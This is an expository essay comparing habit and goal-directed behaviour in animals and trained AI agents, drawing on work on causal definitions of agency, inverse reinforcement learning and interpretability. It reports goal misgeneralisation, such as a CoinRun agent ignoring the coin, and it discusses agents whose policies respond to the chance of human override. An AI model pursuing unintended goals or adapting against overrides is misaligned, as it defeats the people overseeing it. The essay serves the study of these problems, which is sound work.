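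In people, it has been hard to reproduce the finding that long training turns goal-directed actions into habits. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts. In one, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some practised each response twice and others 33 times, and then the experimenters visibly disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. The students who had practised more were no more likely to keep trying to avoid a shock that could no longer come. An overseer therefore can't assume from millions of training steps that a network has only habits.

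### Breaking the link between action and outcome

Contingency degradation removes the animal's influence over whether food arrives, without changing the food's value. In 1980, Hammond gave rats a chance of food for the first press in any second, then added a chance of food at the end of every second without a press. When the two chances were equal, pressing made no difference to how much food arrived, and the rats did not keep it up. This result is harder to interpret because eating the free food also leaves less time for pressing.

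Balleine and Dickinson (1998) avoided this problem by varying the kind of food. Each press had a 5 per cent chance of producing one food. They then added free food, which had a 5 per cent chance of arriving in each second without a press. Rats that received the same food for free pressed less than rats that received a different one. Both groups had free food to eat, but the rats in the second group could still influence which food they got.

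A harsher version of the test makes the action counterproductive. In a 1998 experiment that Nelson describes, rats pressed two levers for pellets. They also received a sugar solution about every 30 seconds, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. Rats that had earned 120 pellets on each lever began to press that lever less, while rats that had earned 360 kept pressing it.

Experimenters often add a test in which no food is given, to score behavior as goal-directed or habitual. In *Inhibiting Rho kinase promotes goal-directed decision making and blocks habitual responding* (2017), animals earned pellets by poking their noses into one opening, and on another day received pellets at the same rate whatever they did at a second opening. The next day both openings were available, but neither produced food. Animals counted as goal-directed if they preferred the first opening, having learned that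 their pokes there produced food, and as habitual if they poked both equally.

### Two kinds of learner

Reinforcement-learning researchers describe the contrast between goals and habits as one between two ways of computing the value of an action. A model-free learner stores a number for each action and adjusts it after each result:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

Here α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and calculates the action's value when it has to choose.

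*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) puts a simulated learner through the rats' procedure. Pressing produces food worth 1 until illness changes the food's worth to −1. The model-free learner goes on pressing because it has not pressed since the food changed, so its estimate of the value of pressing is still near 1. The model-based learner works out that pressing leads to food now worth −1, and stops.

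Passing the devaluation test doesn't prove that a learner plans by forming possible future actions and evaluating their predicted consequences. It could instead store a forecast of which outcomes tend to follow each action and multiply that forecast by the outcomes' current values. Such a learner would stop pressing for the nauseating food without planning. *Predictive representations* (2024) reviews learners of this kind, which can be detected by changing the routes instead of the rewards, because their stored forecasts are then out of date. The match between habits and model-free learning is also disputed. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) cites newer accounts in which habits grow through repetition.

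### The two-step task

Devaluation is slow to arrange and gives few measurements per subject. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task that can distinguish the two kinds of learner over many choices. A participant first picks option A or option B. A leads to a blue screen 70 per cent of the time and to a red screen otherwise, and B does the reverse. Each screen offers a second choice that may or may not pay, and the chances of payment drift slowly so that there is always something to learn.

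The informative trials are those in which the first choice leads to its less likely screen. Suppose B usually leads to the red screen and A rarely does, but a participant picks A, lands on red, and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to pick A again because a reward followed it, whereas a model-based learner becomes more likely to pick B because B leads to red more often.

| What happened after choosing A | Model-free learner leans towards | Model-based learner leans towards |
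|---|---|---|
| Blue screen (likely), reward | A | A |
| Blue screen (likely), no reward | B | B |
| Red screen (unlikely), reward | A | B |
| Red screen (unlikely), no reward | B | A |

Daw and colleagues found both influences in people's choices.

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind gave a version of the task to an artificial recurrent network. Some of a recurrent network's activations carry over from one moment to the next and serve as a memory. They trained the network with a model-free algorithm over many runs of the task, then froze its weights. In new runs it still adapted to the changing rewards, using only its memory, and its choices matched the model-based column. Evidently, the kind of algorithm used to train a network doesn't determine what kind of learner it becomes.

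Researchers have since used the task on other artificial agents. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) simulates an agent that combines a complex mechanism with a simpler one. It reports the model-based pattern in the complex mechanism and the model-free pattern in the simpler one.

### Simple rules that look like planning

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed by simulation that a model-free strategy can produce the model-based pattern. One cause is the method of analysis. In some versions of the task, one screen is much better than the other for long stretches, and a competent learner of either kind mostly picks the option that leads there. Rewards after likely transitions then tend to come when the learner is already making the better choice, which it would have repeated anyway. The usual comparison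 of one trial with the next can therefore make a model-free learner look model-based. Analysts can correct for this by also taking into account whether the choice was the better one at the time.

That correction does not account for a learner that has found a shortcut. After enough practice, the learner could use the last result as a cue and follow four fixed rules: after a reward on blue choose A, after no reward on blue choose B, after a reward on red choose B, and after no reward on red choose A. These rules reproduce the whole model-based column of the table, although the learner never uses a model of where A and B lead. This objection applies to Wang's network because its long training gave it ample opportunity to find such rules, far more than a person has had who has just read the instructions.

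Later experimenters have changed the task itself. The version in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* sometimes swaps the transitions, so that A leads mostly to red, and signals the swap. Following the four rules then leads to the wrong option. But a network trained on many signalled swaps could learn eight rules instead, four for each arrangement. Success after a swap is much stronger evidence if training never included swaps, although a network that fails may then simply have no way to take in the signal.

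The task can also be changed so that planning earns more reward. Simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) showed that model-based choice earns no more than model-free choice in the original task. Training that rewards only results would therefore do little to favour model-based choice in a network, and a model-free pattern would reveal little about what the network could do in other tasks. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022) analyses data from a newer version in which model-based choice earns more. Even in that version, choices alone may not rule out a clever set of rules, which is one reason some researchers look for planning inside the network.

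### What the subject must be able to learn

All of these tests assume that the subject can find out about the change, and even rats sometimes don't. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. They injected half the rats with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, straight after a session with the sugar, and the other half six hours later, too late to link the illness with the sugar. In a test without sugar the next day, the rats injected straight after the session performed the second action less than the other rats did, but the first action just as much.

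In a second experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again before the test did perform the first action less, so an observer who had measured only that action in the earlier experiment might have mistaken it for a habit. Balleine and colleagues conclude that for actions further from the reward, the animal must experience the food as unpleasant before the lost value affects what it does. The psychologist Robert Rescorla had found that responding dropped after a single pairing of the food with illness, without a second taste. Balleine and colleagues attribute his result to how close the actions in his apparatus were to the food.

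A frozen policy poses a more basic problem. The DIII-D controller cannot learn on the real tokamak that its target shape has lost its value. If it keeps issuing the same commands after its engineers stop wanting that shape, this is not evidence of a habit, because the controller had no information about the change. Contingency degradation has the same problem. A simulator could hold the plasma on target whatever the controller does, but a policy with no memory could not discover that its commands no longer affected whether the plasma stayed there.

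Wang's network could in principle learn of a lost reward through its activations, if its training had prepared it to use such information. Engineers can directly change the target of a controller that takes targets as inputs but, as with the wheeled robot, a system that follows its input by a fixed rule would also pass. They could also resume training, but if the system then repeats the old action and gets a bad score, even a model-free learner will change its behaviour. To match the rats' test, the system would have to experience the devalued outcome without performing the action that used to produce it.

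Besides allowing repeatable tests, trained machines can be copied exactly, so an experimenter can alter one copy and leave the other unchanged, as Schulz and Scheuber (2026) point out in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*. Adams had to compare rats with other rats, but an engineer can devalue an outcome for one network, compare it with its untouched copy, and attribute any reliable difference to the devaluation. Schulz and Scheuber also distinguish a changed disposition from a lost ability. If further training makes a network stop pursuing an outcome, the engineer still has to check that it can pursue that outcome when rewarded for it, since the training may have damaged the skill.

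## Would the system act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as any kind of system that would adopt a different policy if its actions influenced the world differently. Psychologists used a similar idea with rats, and learned more by changing what a lever press brought than by watching more presses. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, even though it stops the water as well as a valve would, because it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider.

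The rock example also counts against Orseau's comparison of agents with devices. The comparison uses only what a system actually does, so it may classify a system as goal-directed when its behavior fits a goal only by luck. Kenton and colleagues add that the comparison has little evidence to use when a system makes a single choice between two options, as in their own main example, because no goal can describe that choice more briefly than the choice itself.

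### A mouse on ice

A mouse stands in the middle square of a row of three and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips to the other side the rest of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Getting the cheese is worth 1 to the mouse, and missing it is worth 0.

A causal graph represents this as variables joined by arrows, here from the mouse's decision to its position and from its position to its utility. An arrow means that changing the first variable would change the second even if all the others stayed fixed. Decision, position and utility are object-level variables, which take a new value on every trial. Kenton and colleagues give each of them a mechanism variable, which sets how the object-level variable depends on the variables with arrows into it. The mechanism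 for position is the slip parameter p, the mechanism for utility is q, and the mechanism for the decision is the mouse's policy.

If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese either by staying on course when the cheese is there or by slipping when it isn't. The probability is p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q), which is 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70. If it goes left, the probability is 0.30.

| p (stays on course) | q (cheese on the right) | Value of going right | Value of going left | Better choice |
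|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |

A mouse that knows about the change switches sides when only one number changes, and returns to the right side when both do. A mouse with a fixed habit of heading for the smell of cheese would do badly in the third row, where trying to approach the cheese usually moves it farther away.

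The mouse has to be able to find out about the change. Its policy can respond if an experimenter alters the ice for every trial and lets the mouse learn, but not if the experimenter lifts the mouse onto the left square after it has chosen, which changes its position on that trial. Kenton and colleagues show how this learning produces an arrow from one mechanism to another. The policy on the second trial depends on what happened on the first, which depended on the ice, so leaving the first trial out of the graph gives an arrow from the ice to the policy.

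### From experiments to decisions and goals

The first algorithm in *Discovering Agents* finds the arrows by experiment. For every pair of variables, including mechanisms, it holds all the others fixed, changes one of the pair and checks whether the other changes. With p held at 0.75, changing q from 0.9 to 0.1 switches the mouse's policy from right to left, so the algorithm draws an arrow from q to the policy. It draws an arrow from p to the policy in the same way.

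These arrows do not yet separate what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. To tell them apart, the algorithm cuts a variable off from its effects and lets the mouse learn that this has happened. If the experimenter hands out cheese on a coin toss, wherever the mouse is standing, the mouse has no reason to adjust to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Utility has no further effects to cut, so the policy still responds to q.

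The algorithm also cuts the decision off from its effects. If the mouse landed on a random side whatever it chose, its policy should stop responding to q. If the policy still responded, the response would have to come from something other than the consequences of the choice. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow "terminal" if it passes both checks.

A second algorithm uses the terminal arrows to label variables. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if one leaves it. Decisions and utilities that these arrows connect belong to the same agent. A third algorithm starts with a proposed description of which agent makes which decisions, and derives the arrows that experiments should find if that description is right.

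### Goals that a simpler graph hides

Kenton and colleagues used the method to correct earlier analyses of AI systems, including one of content recommenders. A recommender rewarded for clicks might push its users towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. In 2021, Everitt and others had suggested rewarding it instead for the clicks that a model of the user predicts. In an ordinary causal graph, the user's altered opinions do not affect this reward, so the recommender seems to have no incentive to alter them.

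However, engineers commonly fit such a model to past clicks. If people began to react differently to recommended content, the fitted model would change, and so would the predicted clicks and the policy trained on them. The recommender would therefore adapt to how its recommendations influence people, which Kenton and colleagues take as a sign of goal-directed influence. This adaptation doesn't appear in the ordinary graph, which leaves out the mechanisms.

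Another example is actor-critic training, in which one network, the critic, predicts the reward for each action and another, the actor, picks the action with the highest prediction. The DIII-D fusion controller also learned with the help of a network that predicted future reward. The algorithms identify the actor and the critic as separate agents. The actor's utility is the reward the critic predicts, and the critic's utility is the accuracy of its predictions. Neither agent's utility is the reward itself, although together they plainly steer towards reward. Kenton and colleagues suggested that one could also draw the pair as a single agent that maximises reward, but did not show why that would be legitimate.

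Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) proved in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that the single-agent graph is a faithful simplification of the detailed one, because corresponding interventions on the two graphs have the same results. An auditor who examined the actor and the critic separately could therefore miss a goal that only the two together have.

The method also applies to human oversight. Kenton and colleagues consider an agent whose actions a person may override. They find an arrow from the override mechanism to the agent's policy, because ignoring the chance of an override would generally lower the agent's utility. To check whether training has made a controller sensitive to overrides, engineers could retrain it with more frequent overrides and compare the two policies.

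### Thermostats and frozen policies

If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, so by this definition the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that designed it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the frozen policy it produces generally is not.

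If engineers reversed the wiring of one of DIII-D's coils, the controller would still read its sensors and adjust its commands as the plasma drifted. But the rule that turns readings into commands would not change, and it might now push the plasma further in the wrong direction. Training in a simulator with the coil reversed would probably have produced a different rule. Similarly, AlphaGo's move-choosing network alone would not adapt if the rules of Go changed, even though Orseau's comparison favours describing it as an agent.

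Tom Everitt, who worked on *Discovering Agents*, extended the point to evolution in a comment on zac_kenton's 2022 forum summary of the same name. On this view, a spinal reflex inherits its agency from evolution, much as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers, because evolution would have produced a different reflex under other conditions. Everitt suggested the term "proper agents" for systems that are agentic in themselves, such as people, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

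Some frozen networks may act differently when their actions have different effects. The recurrent network that Jane Wang and colleagues trained on the two-step task adapted to changing rewards with its weights frozen, using only its memory. A chess program that searches through future moves would also choose differently if someone changed the rules its search uses. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) arranges such cases on a continuum from fixed procedures, through adjustable policies and planners, to systems that generate new policies while in use. A policy generated in use does not exist before deployment, so engineers have to verify whatever generates it. For an ordinary frozen controller, the training process generated the policy, and the customer does not receive that process.

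Jørgensen and colleagues point out that the definition of an agent has a loophole: any variable qualifies if the observer assigns it a utility function that is always zero, since no other behaviour would score higher. They therefore call something a non-trivial agent only if its behaviour also differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms, which a rock's never does. They prove that, under certain conditions, parts whose mechanisms never respond to anything else cannot form a non-trivial agent when described as a single unit. Under those conditions, connecting several frozen controllers would not create a non-trivial agent.

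### Reviewing a finished product

A regulator should not assume that a system is harmless because it is not an agent. A frozen controller can steer the plasma just as well as one that could adapt, as long as the coils work as they did in training. Kenton and colleagues say that anyone looking for goal-directed behaviour will often need to include the process that created the system in their analysis.

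This makes the test hard to apply to a finished product. A reviewer who has only a frozen policy with no memory already knows the result. To learn more, the reviewer needs the training code, the simulator, the reward function and enough computing power to retrain the system under altered conditions. With the EAST fusion controller, for example, engineers could raise the threshold for the bonus from 100 to 150 kiloamperes and retrain. If the new controller formed the diverted shape at about 150 kiloamperes, the bonus had probably determined the timing. If it still formed the shape at about 100, the physics of the machine would more likely explain the timing. Either result would explain why training produced the behaviour, but the original controller might still pursue something else in conditions that training never covered.

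Engineers would have to retrain the system at least once for each mechanism they alter. They would usually have to compare groups of runs, because chance in training can produce different policies under identical conditions. The proof that the algorithms are correct avoids this problem because it relies on the assumption that an agent never switches between equally good policies without a reason.

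The number of experiments also grows quickly with the number of variables. In reply to a question, zac_kenton estimated that the work required grows with the square of the number of variables, but said he had not considered this in detail. The number of pairs does grow that way, but to rule out an arrow, the algorithm as written must also try every combination of settings for the remaining variables. With ten object-level variables, ten mechanisms and two settings for each, there are 380 ordered pairs to check and up to 262,144 combinations for each pair. Further assumptions allow faster methods, and an engineer can merge variables to reduce their number.

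Kenton and colleagues worked out their examples on paper, without training any networks. Everitt thinks the work is mainly valuable for clarifying concepts such as influence and incentive, and wrote that whether practical algorithms exist is "almost irrelevant". An overseer can still use the definition to choose which few experiments to run.

### The rats' tests as causal interventions

Two tests that psychologists use on rats can be interpreted as interventions on a causal graph, like those of Kenton and colleagues, though they do not make this comparison and it is not a finding of either field. On this interpretation, outcome devaluation changes the utility mechanism, and contingency degradation changes the mechanism by which the action produces the outcome. *The three principles of action* comes close to this description without using graphs. It says that a goal-directed rat stops pressing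 when either the action's ability to obtain food or the value of the food is altered.

The mouse example needs one more variable to show the match, because q determines where the cheese is, whereas devaluation changes what the cheese is worth. The new variable represents whether the mouse gets the cheese, and it goes between the mouse's position and its utility. The experimenter devalues the cheese by tainting it, so that getting it is worth −1 instead of 1. Going right is then worth −0.70 and going left −0.30, so an informed mouse goes left.

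Contingency degradation leaves the value of the cheese alone. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* gives the standard measure of contingency:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

If going left counts as not going right, the contingency between going right and getting cheese starts at 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. Setting p to 0.5 reduces it to zero, and setting p to 0.25 makes it −0.40, which resembles the experiment in which pressing a lever delayed the sugar. The negative contingency is the better test for this mouse because at zero the mouse loses nothing if it keeps going right, whereas a rat that keeps pressing a useless lever wastes effort.

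The formalism in *Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) similarly treats a change to a player's payoffs and a change to a mechanism as different kinds of intervention, and recalculates the behaviour of the whole system after each.

However, the causal definition is more lenient than the psychologists' standard. Psychologists call the lever pressing of Adams's long-trained rats a habit, even though the rats pressed less once the lever delivered the repellent food again. Kenton and colleagues allow a system to learn about a change through repeated trials, so these rats would count as agents under their definition. A system can therefore pass the causal test by habit alone, if the consequences of its actions gradually correct the habit.

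How quickly a system adapts is informative, as well as whether it adapts at all. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) simulates contingency degradation in a learning agent. The longer the agent had been trained with reward, the more slowly it reduced its response rate. A test that checked only whether the agent adapted, and gave it plenty of time to do so, would miss this difference.

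Schulz and Scheuber propose a machine test closer to the stricter procedure used with rats. An engineer would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length, set the reward for an outcome to zero in a separate phase, and then test both copies without feedback so that they cannot learn during the test. They would also check whether each copy still knows which response earns which outcome, and switch off the pathway from cue to response if it can be identified. They include this last step because a network can solve a simple task in many ways, which limits what researchers can learn from its behaviour alone.

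### Choosing the variables

The labels that the algorithms assign depend on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with three variables: a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the graph, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the utility. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out the readings instead makes it the utility. Each description is reasonable, but an auditor who ends the graph too early could conclude that the goal is to build this thermometer.

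Ryan Carey, who had worked on the earlier recommender analysis, objected in the forum discussion that the method also needs someone to decide what counts as a policy and what counts as a representation of an action's influence. He asked whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen, and doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. He thought the definition mostly clarifies how hard it is to identify agents. Everitt replied that the division into mechanisms and object-level variables follows naturally if the same situation repeats.

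Repetition does not settle every case. The wheeled robot that follows a supplied direction has a frozen policy, and reversing the direction changes where it goes. Two engineers with the same data can disagree about whether the robot adapted to a new goal, solely because they draw the graph differently. One who treats the direction as part of the utility mechanism will conclude that it did, while one who treats the direction as an ordinary input will conclude that the policy never changed.

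Some systems also violate the assumptions behind the proof. The algorithms merge a person and a robot into a single agent when the two share one utility, as in a design where the robot learns what the person wants by watching. When an agent can affect its own utility only by influencing another agent's policy, the algorithms may fail to label its choices as decisions. The proof also requires that experimenters can set each mechanism to any deterministic rule, and that agents respond optimally. Engineers can nearly achieve that control over mechanisms in a simulator, but a regulator can't set how millions of users respond to recommended videos.

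### Adaptation by degrees

Several later works replace the yes-or-no verdict with degrees. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it performs after a change, and how many changes of environment and of goal it can handle. Using degrees makes the result for frozen policies less awkward. A person who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve warmer fur. Similarly, a controller with a memory may adjust within a single run, while one without a memory adapts only when its engineers retrain it. A controller that takes targets as inputs can score well on changes of goal but poorly on changes in the effects of its actions.

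Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, also build on the causal definition. They say a system has "functional agency" if it generates actions towards an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes to maintain its performance. They rate systems on each of these abilities. A thermostat reacts to the temperature but has no model of what its actions cause and does not adapt. An advanced robotic gripper can update its policy when one of its fingers becomes less responsive. They credit the gripper with a model of what its actions cause, but a language model only with correlations between prompts and responses. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they show that being able to talk need not raise a system's score on such a scale.

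Jørgensen and colleagues measured how well an agent description predicts the effects of interventions. They simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, who voted on how much pollution to allow. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with its own utility function. When countries took the median vote, the prediction error was 88.6 per cent lower than when assuming no change. Under a more elaborate voting scheme, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, it was 95.0 per cent lower. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the agent description did 9.3 per cent worse than assuming no change. The same approach could in principle work for a training process or a controller with a memory, by simulating changes to the machine instead of to citizens' preferences.

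### What adaptation implies about the inside

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt proved that any system that performs well under a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The better the system performs, the more accurate the model must be, and optimal performance requires an exact model. Their proof reconstructs the model from the policies the system adopts under the different changes, so an observer with access to those policies could recover the model without examining the network's internals.

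*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a similar result for systems that can pursue many goals in one environment. It recovers the environment's true dynamics from the system's policy, and suggests using the recovered model to debug the system's behaviour. Handling many goals requires less causal knowledge than handling many changes to the environment, because the system need not represent which of two simultaneous events causes the other.

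*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an agent as a map from interventions to policies. In its example, a system answers questions about the weather from measurements that include a report on the wind. When the wind measurements become unreliable, a robustly capable agent stops repeating the report and infers the wind from its other measurements or from how common wind is. Under this definition, a policy that can't adapt is a map that gives the same policy for every intervention. Good performance in one environment is not enough for the theorems about world models to apply to such a policy, so an overseer cannot infer that a controller has a causal model of its usual machine from how well it controls that machine.

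## When behaviour fits several goals, how can one tell which was learned?

Evidence that a system pursues a goal does not show which goal it is. In CliffWorld, a utility function narrower than the designers' reward predicted the system's path better than the reward did. Research in inverse reinforcement learning, the field from which MEG takes its technique, has found that how much an observer can infer about the reward function behind a policy depends on what the observer already knows about the system and its surroundings.

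### Rewards that share a policy

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which reward functions an observer cannot tell apart. Their observer sees the whole policy and knows what every action does and how the system turns rewards into actions. One rule for turning rewards into actions makes better actions exponentially more probable, as in the mouse and cheese example for MEG. Under that rule, two reward functions produce the same policy only if they differ in at most two ways. One function may add bonuses for entering certain states and take them back when the system leaves, so they cancel out over time. It may also shift reward between the possible results of an action, as long as the average stays the same.

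The mouse on ice illustrates the second kind of difference. A quarter of the time, it slips to the side it did not choose. Mouse A gets a reward of 1 for ending up on the right, while Mouse B gets its rewards mostly for slipping.

| Mouse | Choice | Reward if it ends up on the right | Reward if it ends up on the left | Average on ice | Reward without ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
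| A | Left | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | Right | 0 | 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| B | Left | 0 | 1/3 | 0.25 | 1/3 |

On ice, each choice has the same value for mouse A as for mouse B, so they behave identically however long anyone watches. When the ice melts, mouse A still prefers the right, but mouse B now prefers the left.

The ambiguity does no harm while the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate prove that, if the observer's assumptions are correct, the inferred reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward in the environment where it was inferred. A system that always takes the best action reveals less, because it never shows how it ranks the others. But if the effects of actions change at all, two rewards that produced the same policy can be as far apart as Skalse and Abate's distance measure allows. Bellot and colleagues found a similar limit for an observer who knows a system's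 goal but not its world model, whereas the observer here knows how the world works but not the goal.

A small mistake about the environment can also make the inferred goal very wrong. If engineers inferred a coil controller's goal using a simulator that was slightly wrong about the plasma, the inferred reward could be about half the maximum distance from the true one, or more. This is a worst case, and some mistakes are harmless. For example, an observer who is wrong only about how consistently the system prefers better actions still recovers the right ranking.

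### Expert winners and incompetent losers

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any reward function fits any policy when paired with a suitable planner. The planner is whatever turns rewards into actions, including all its biases and mistakes. A chess program that wins every game may have the goal of winning and a good planner, or the goal of losing and a planner that always picks the worst move for its goal. An observer who does not know the planner cannot tell which by watching more games, because the result holds even if the observer knows what the program would do in every position.

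Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't identify the goal either. Reversing both the goal and the planner takes only a short extra instruction, so an incompetent agent trying to lose is about as simple an explanation as an expert trying to win. Some useless explanations are simpler still, such as a planner that ignores its reward and always produces the observed policy. They argue, without a formal proof, that a reasonable account of a person is more complex than these because human biases are so irregular. That argument may not apply to a trained network, but the goal and planner can be reversed for any policy.

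A hand of poker illustrates the problem. Alice has a full house, and only one of the 990 hands Bob could hold would beat hers. Bob has been playing very confidently, but Alice calls instead of folding. She may want his money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the one hand that beats hers. Either goal explains the call, even though the two are exact opposites in this situation.

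Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure could tell which explanation was right. Under one explanation, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Under the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. This method works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. Working out what a quantity represents is also the main difficulty in reading a neural network.

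Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring a goal from behaviour requires assumptions that the behaviour itself cannot justify. For a trained network, the training record can support some of these assumptions. If a chess program was rewarded for winning, training is far more likely to have produced a program that tries to win and is good at it than one that tries to lose but always picks the worst move for doing so. But the record cannot rule out other goals that would have earned the same reward.

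### Coins at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the problem in trained networks in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system in new conditions competently pursues a goal other than the one its designers meant it to learn. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues then placed it at random, the agent still avoided the dangers but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

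This behaviour fits a goal of moving right and also a goal of reaching the wall. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right, so it had learned to move right rather than to get the coin. The critic that had helped to train the agent had learned to associate reward with the wall instead. It gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to those values.

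Orseau's comparison of agents and devices was used in a small grid world to tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill. One policy reliably walked to where the goal used to be, and the comparison gave it a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. Another policy had memorised a single route and moved at random when it started elsewhere, and its probability of being an agent was 0.07.

In other tests, the right behaviour is less clear. One agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Its reward had been correct in every training maze, but nothing in those mazes determined whether it should look for the colour or the shape. Another agent was trained to open chests with keys, and was rewarded for each chest it opened, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In testing, when keys outnumbered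 chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half were useless. Occasionally it also tried to collect the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed how many keys it already had.

A little variety in training was often enough to prevent the CoinRun failure. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agent pursued it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result from a replication, in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level found coins anywhere in the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that kept learning in the changed levels went for the coin with no reward information there. These remedies are easy to apply in CoinRun because the designers know that the coin's position needs to vary.

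### Inside the maze solver

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues searched the activations of one of Langosco's networks for its goals. During training, each maze had a piece of cheese somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at its top right. Reaching the cheese earned 10 points and ended the episode. The network trained on 100,000 mazes for 200 million steps. It has 3.5 million weights. It takes in a small colour picture of the maze and gives a probability for each of four moves and for staying put.

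Mini and colleagues first studied the network's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes with cheese outside the usual corner. In each maze, the routes to the cheese and the corner separated at a fork. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of the mazes. In others it headed for the corner but sometimes stopped short. A statistical model using only three distances between the cheese, the fork and the corner predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese.

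One of those distances was the straight line from the fork to the cheese, which can pass through walls that the network cannot. It still helped predict the choice after Mini and colleagues accounted for how far the network would have to walk. They infer that seeing cheese nearby activates the network's pursuit of it, and that the network has several goals that depend on context. An observer could instead ascribe one utility function that weighs closeness to the cheese against closeness to the corner, and the choices at the fork do not distinguish between these descriptions.

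About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, called channels. Each grid corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. By comparing mazes with cheese in different places, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels in which the high values moved with the cheese. To test whether the network used this information, they replaced the activations in those channels with activations from another maze while the network was processing the first.

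Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The information about cheese location in these channels therefore affects the network's move. The channels also carry something else, because the replacement sometimes changed the move even when the cheese was in the same place. When the cheese was in a different place but the move stayed the same, both locations may have required that move, or other parts of the network may have outweighed the edit.

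Mini and colleagues also redirected the network by hand. When they raised a single activation in channel 55, out of 32,768 activations in that layer, the network often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese, targeted every square in turn, and calculated how likely the network was to take each step of the direct route. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average probability per step was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. A network that took each correct step with probability 0.695 would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move or a pause only about 3 times in 100, though it might still arrive after a detour.

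Putting real cheese on the target square redirected the network more effectively than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of tracking cheese that they did not find.

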